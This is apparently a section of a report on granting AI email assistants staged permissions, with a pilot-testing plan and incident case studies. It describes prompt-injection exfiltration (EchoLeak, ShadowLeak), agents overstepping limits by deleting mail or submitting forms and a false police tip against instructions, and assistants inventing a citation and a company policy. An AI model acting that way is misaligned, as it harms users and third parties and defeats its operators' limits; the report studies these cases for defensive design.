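Unlike the government trials, Stage 2 compares the same kind of people with and without the drafting right. The checkers do not know which group a reply came from. Checking 800 replies at three minutes each takes 40 hours, which costs $12,000 if a lawyer does it at $300 an hour. A check of this size would probably reveal a rise in serious errors from 1% to 5%, but it would miss a rise from 1% to 2% about four times in five.

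The limit of three errors in 50 balances false alarms against delay. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the firm has about a 10% chance of stopping unnecessarily during the eight weeks. If the rate is 5%, it has a 71% chance of stopping within two weeks and a 91% chance within four. The condition about confidential messages needs no such calculation because a single incident justifies finding out what happened.

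The doctors missed two-thirds of faulty drafts, so many firms would probably fail the test of planted dates in stage 3. A firm that fails could continue the pilot by having its lawyers write replies about deadlines themselves and keeping the drafts for other mail. It should not raise the limit in order to pass.

Stages 5 to 7 cover only confirmations, because this firm keeps all other mail at draft-only. If each of the 20 users sends three confirmations a day, stage 5 produces about 1,200. They all use one template, so the firm should also test cancelled and moved appointments. Because the wording is fixed, a second confirmation with the wrong time is more likely to result from a fault than from chance.

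As soon as a stop condition occurs, the administrator on duty can withdraw a right within the hour without anyone else's approval. Restoring it requires both a partner and the compliance officer. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through stage 2, the firm starts a new eight-week count but keeps the same two groups. Both groups would use the new model, so the comparison would still be fair.

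## Incidents at the reading, drafting and sending stages

Because the pilot trials did not count wrong messages, most of what outsiders know about how these assistants fail comes from reports of individual incidents. A good report shows that a failure is possible and how it happened. A firm can then consider whether the assistant would have done the same damage with fewer permissions. Some of the best-known cases are flaws that researchers demonstrated before any attacker is known to have used them. Others happened in a developer's own tests. People lost money or mail in only a few cases.

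### Data that left through a reading assistant

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained a prompt injection written to look like ordinary business correspondence. If the employee later asked Copilot about her work, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the hidden instructions. Its answer would then include confidential details in a form that her own software passed to the attacker without her clicking on anything.

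Copilot could not send email by itself, but the attack did not require that. A read-only assistant may still disclose what it reads if the program that displays its answers can contact outside servers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. These scores measure potential rather than actual damage. In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but the term is accurate only in that Copilot is a real product.

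*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The request came from the supplier's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no evidence of a public campaign against victims here either.

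Moving the assistant to a lower stage would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the only stage below reading is no access. A firm can instead limit what the assistant reads. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outsiders' email from internal documents, and say that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options for this. That would be awkward for a law firm, whose clients are all outsiders. ShadowLeak has an easier remedy, which is to stop the assistant from browsing the web while it reads the mailbox, because the two permissions look harmless separately but together let it send information out.

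### Confidential emails in the wrong folders

Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise messages labelled confidential, even where a company had set data-loss rules to prevent it. Microsoft detected the fault, which involved no attacker, on 21 January 2026 and began releasing a fix in early February. The fault affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders. DIGIT adds that inboxes were unaffected, although a thread in the sent folder can include the incoming messages.

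The harm is hard to judge. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says the fault led to privacy breaches. But the affected folders hold mail the user wrote, and she is normally entitled to read a summary of it. The fault would matter more in a shared mailbox, or at a firm that had promised a client that it would keep AI away from his file.

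Copilot was only reading, so the only lower stage was again to disconnect it. The firm's limit failed because it relied on software to recognise a label, and that software had a bug. An administrator can test for this each month by putting a harmless message marked confidential in every folder and asking the assistant to summarise each one. The test needs to cover every folder because checking only the inbox would have missed this fault.

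### A court citation that passed review

The drafting stage relies on a person to catch mistakes, and in 2025 Anthropic's lawyers failed to catch one. They were defending the company against a copyright suit by Universal Music Group and other music publishers. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* reports that the lawyers gave Claude a link to an article in *The American Statistician* and asked it to format a legal citation. Claude got the journal, year and link right but made up the title and authors. A manual review missed this and several wording errors that Claude had added to the footnotes, and the lawyers filed the citation in court as part of an expert witness's testimony.

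The publishers' lawyers noticed the citation error, and the judge demanded an explanation. Anthropic's attorney had to apologise. The company called the error "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority", since the article exists and supports the witness's point.

Claude could not file anything, so draft-only access worked as designed, but the error still got through. If Claude had only found the article and someone had copied the details from its first page, the error would probably not have happened, because people who mistype citations seldom invent authors. The correct link may have made the citation look checked. A reviewer who clicked it would have reached a real article on the right subject and would have spotted the problem only by comparing the names.

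The publishers' lawyers also had good reason to look for mistakes. A client has less reason to check a reply from her own lawyer, so she might not discover a wrong deadline until she has missed it.

### Deleting mail

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. In February 2026, the agent began deleting mail from her inbox without asking. She described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

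Yue had taken some care with the agent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had managed a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive. She attributed the failure to her real inbox being too big. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when it runs out of space, it compresses earlier text, which can remove an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Weeks of testing on a small inbox would not have revealed this problem.

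The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says it reportedly tried to delete them. Both accounts rely on what Yue posted online.

Read-only access would have prevented the deletions. Draft-only access should have prevented them too, but Microsoft's drafting permission also covers deleting. Deletion therefore needs its own permission. Where the provider doesn't offer one, the firm has to remove the deletion tool in the assistant's settings.

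Unlike a sent message, a deletion isn't seen by anyone outside the firm, and the lawyer can often recover the messages if she notices soon enough. But she may have a legal duty to preserve emails that an assistant would treat as clutter. It is safer for the assistant to move messages to a folder called "To delete", which the lawyer checks and empties herself, so that she has the same chance to catch a mistake as she does with an unsent draft.

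Yue's attempts to stop the agent also failed because they were messages to the agent itself. A message telling an assistant to stop is another written instruction, and it can fail the same way as the one the assistant has just ignored. The lawyer should know how to use her phone to withdraw the assistant's access through the mail provider, and practise doing so before she needs to.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's answer

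On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date, but linked to a page that said they could not claim it after travelling.

Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months asking for the money. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

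The case went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decision turns on negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on it.
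- The customer lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

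The same reasoning applies to email. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a stranger on its website, it will struggle to deny responsibility for a message sent to a client from its own address. A law firm would find this even harder, because clients pay it for advice they can rely on.

The small-claims decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not say what would have been enough, so a firm that reviews every tenth reply can't tell from the decision whether it would be safe. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost that argument because it never produced them. Another company with a clear disclaimer might do better.

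The case is also weak evidence about how language models fail, because Air Canada never explained what type of chatbot it used. A human reviewer who knew the policy could have caught the mistake, but a grieving customer would have had to wait for the review. The airline's bereavement page was correct, and the harm came from letting the chatbot restate it, so a simpler safeguard would have been to limit the chatbot to finding and displaying that page.

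### An invented policy from customer support

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One user asked customer support why and, Fortune reports, received an email signed "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

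There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The user shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and other customers cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune calls this a wave of cancellations, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that cancellations reportedly followed. Neither gives a number.

This is the clearest example of unattended sending going wrong, and an employee reviewing the draft would probably have stopped it from being sent. Unlike a wrong court date, the mistake could be spotted without opening another document, because anyone who knew the product would know whether it was limited to one device. A new recruit might still have approved the draft, because the policy sounded plausible and explained what the user was seeing.

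Software that sorts mail by topic would have classed the question as harmless, because login complaints are routine in customer support. A company granting permissions by message type might well have automated replies to them early. This reply did damage because it announced a rule that affected every customer. A company can guard against this by letting an unattended assistant quote only policies from an approved list and sending anything else to a person. It should also tell customers when software wrote a reply, because customers who know this may ask for confirmation before they cancel.

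### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which Claude claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

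Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. That may be right, but the tip could still have wasted a day of a detective's time.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never got that far. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip had therefore gone unnoticed for 72 days, and the police learned of it nine days after Anthropic did. They called the delay "unacceptable".

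*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's own account, describes several kinds of unintended action and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The police tip had little impact partly by luck, because the spam filter that caught it belonged to the police.

In another case from the same investigation, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The draft-only limit existed only as a written instruction, so it failed when the model misjudged which click was the last one. With a mail connector, a firm can remove the sending tool and leave the drafting tool, but in a web browser the model uses clicks both to fill in a form and to submit it, so the firm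 needs software that blocks the submission itself.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic reduced its models' permissions in response, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also said that its new blocking tools stopped every one of the reported cases in tests. That is a sensible minimum, but tools built after a set of incidents ought to stop those incidents, so the result is little evidence that they would stop the next one.

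CBS News reported an earlier test in which Claude wrote emails reporting a crime to the FBI. The emails were never sent, so the FBI didn't have to check whether the crime was real. Haiku's tip would have been equally harmless if Haiku had been unable to submit a form.

### Harm, near misses and lower stages

| Case | Rights used | Type of evidence | Would fewer rights have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
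| EchoLeak | Read | Demonstrated flaw | Only by excluding outsiders' email or disconnecting Copilot |
| ShadowLeak | Read mail, browse the web | Demonstrated flaw | Yes, without web browsing |
| Copilot's confidential emails | Read | Fault in a live service | Only by disconnecting Copilot |
| Anthropic's court citation | Draft | Error in a real court filing | Probably, if Claude had only found the article |
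| Yue's inbox | Read, delete | User's report of lost mail | Yes |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Answer customers directly | Proven loss to a customer | Probably, if the chatbot had only displayed the policy |
| Cursor | Send unattended | False email to a customer | Probably, if an informed employee had reviewed the reply |
| Philadelphia police tip | Submit web forms | Test that reached outsiders | Yes |

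Moffatt's loss, which came to less than a thousand dollars, is the only one to have gone before a court or tribunal. EchoLeak has the highest severity score but no known victims. The attention these cases received is a very poor guide to the harm they caused. It would still be wrong to ignore EchoLeak, because an attacker who found a similar flaw before researchers did would not disclose it.

Staging helps least at the reading stage, where the remedies are narrower access and fewer outside connections. It helps more once an assistant can delete or send messages, but in the Cursor case it would have helped only if the reviewer knew the facts. Doctors in experiments missed two-thirds of faulty drafts, which is a reason to read "probably" in the table cautiously.

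### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Eight cases cannot show how often assistants fail, because nobody knows how many messages assistants handled without trouble or how many failures went unreported. Journalists and incident databases mostly learn of failures that someone chose to publish. Yue's story spread partly because her job is to make AI safe. If an assistant at a small law firm sent the wrong deadline, the firm would probably tell only the client and its own insurer.

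Even a company with complete records can struggle to calculate a meaningful incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests, rather than email incidents. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. When it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four and nothing else as serious.

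Dividing incidents by transcripts gives one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the last. Claude had not become any safer between the two searches. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because Anthropic had deliberately added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely. An email supplier could make its assistant's incident rate look just as low by counting every newsletter the assistant summarised along with the few replies about court dates.

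Outsiders usually have even less information. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year the models it uses internally had acted outside their authorised limits (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

Controlled tests can measure how often incidents occur. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents contacted real people. The agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But the institute had lowered the models' safeguards, so this rate can't be applied to an office assistant with its safeguards on.

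A firm can get a more useful estimate of errors by checking a random sample of its own assistant's replies, as in the pilot plan above, and counting both the errors a reviewer caught and those that reached a client. Published incidents are most useful for deciding what reviewers should look for, such as invented policies, missing emails and messages to unintended recipients.
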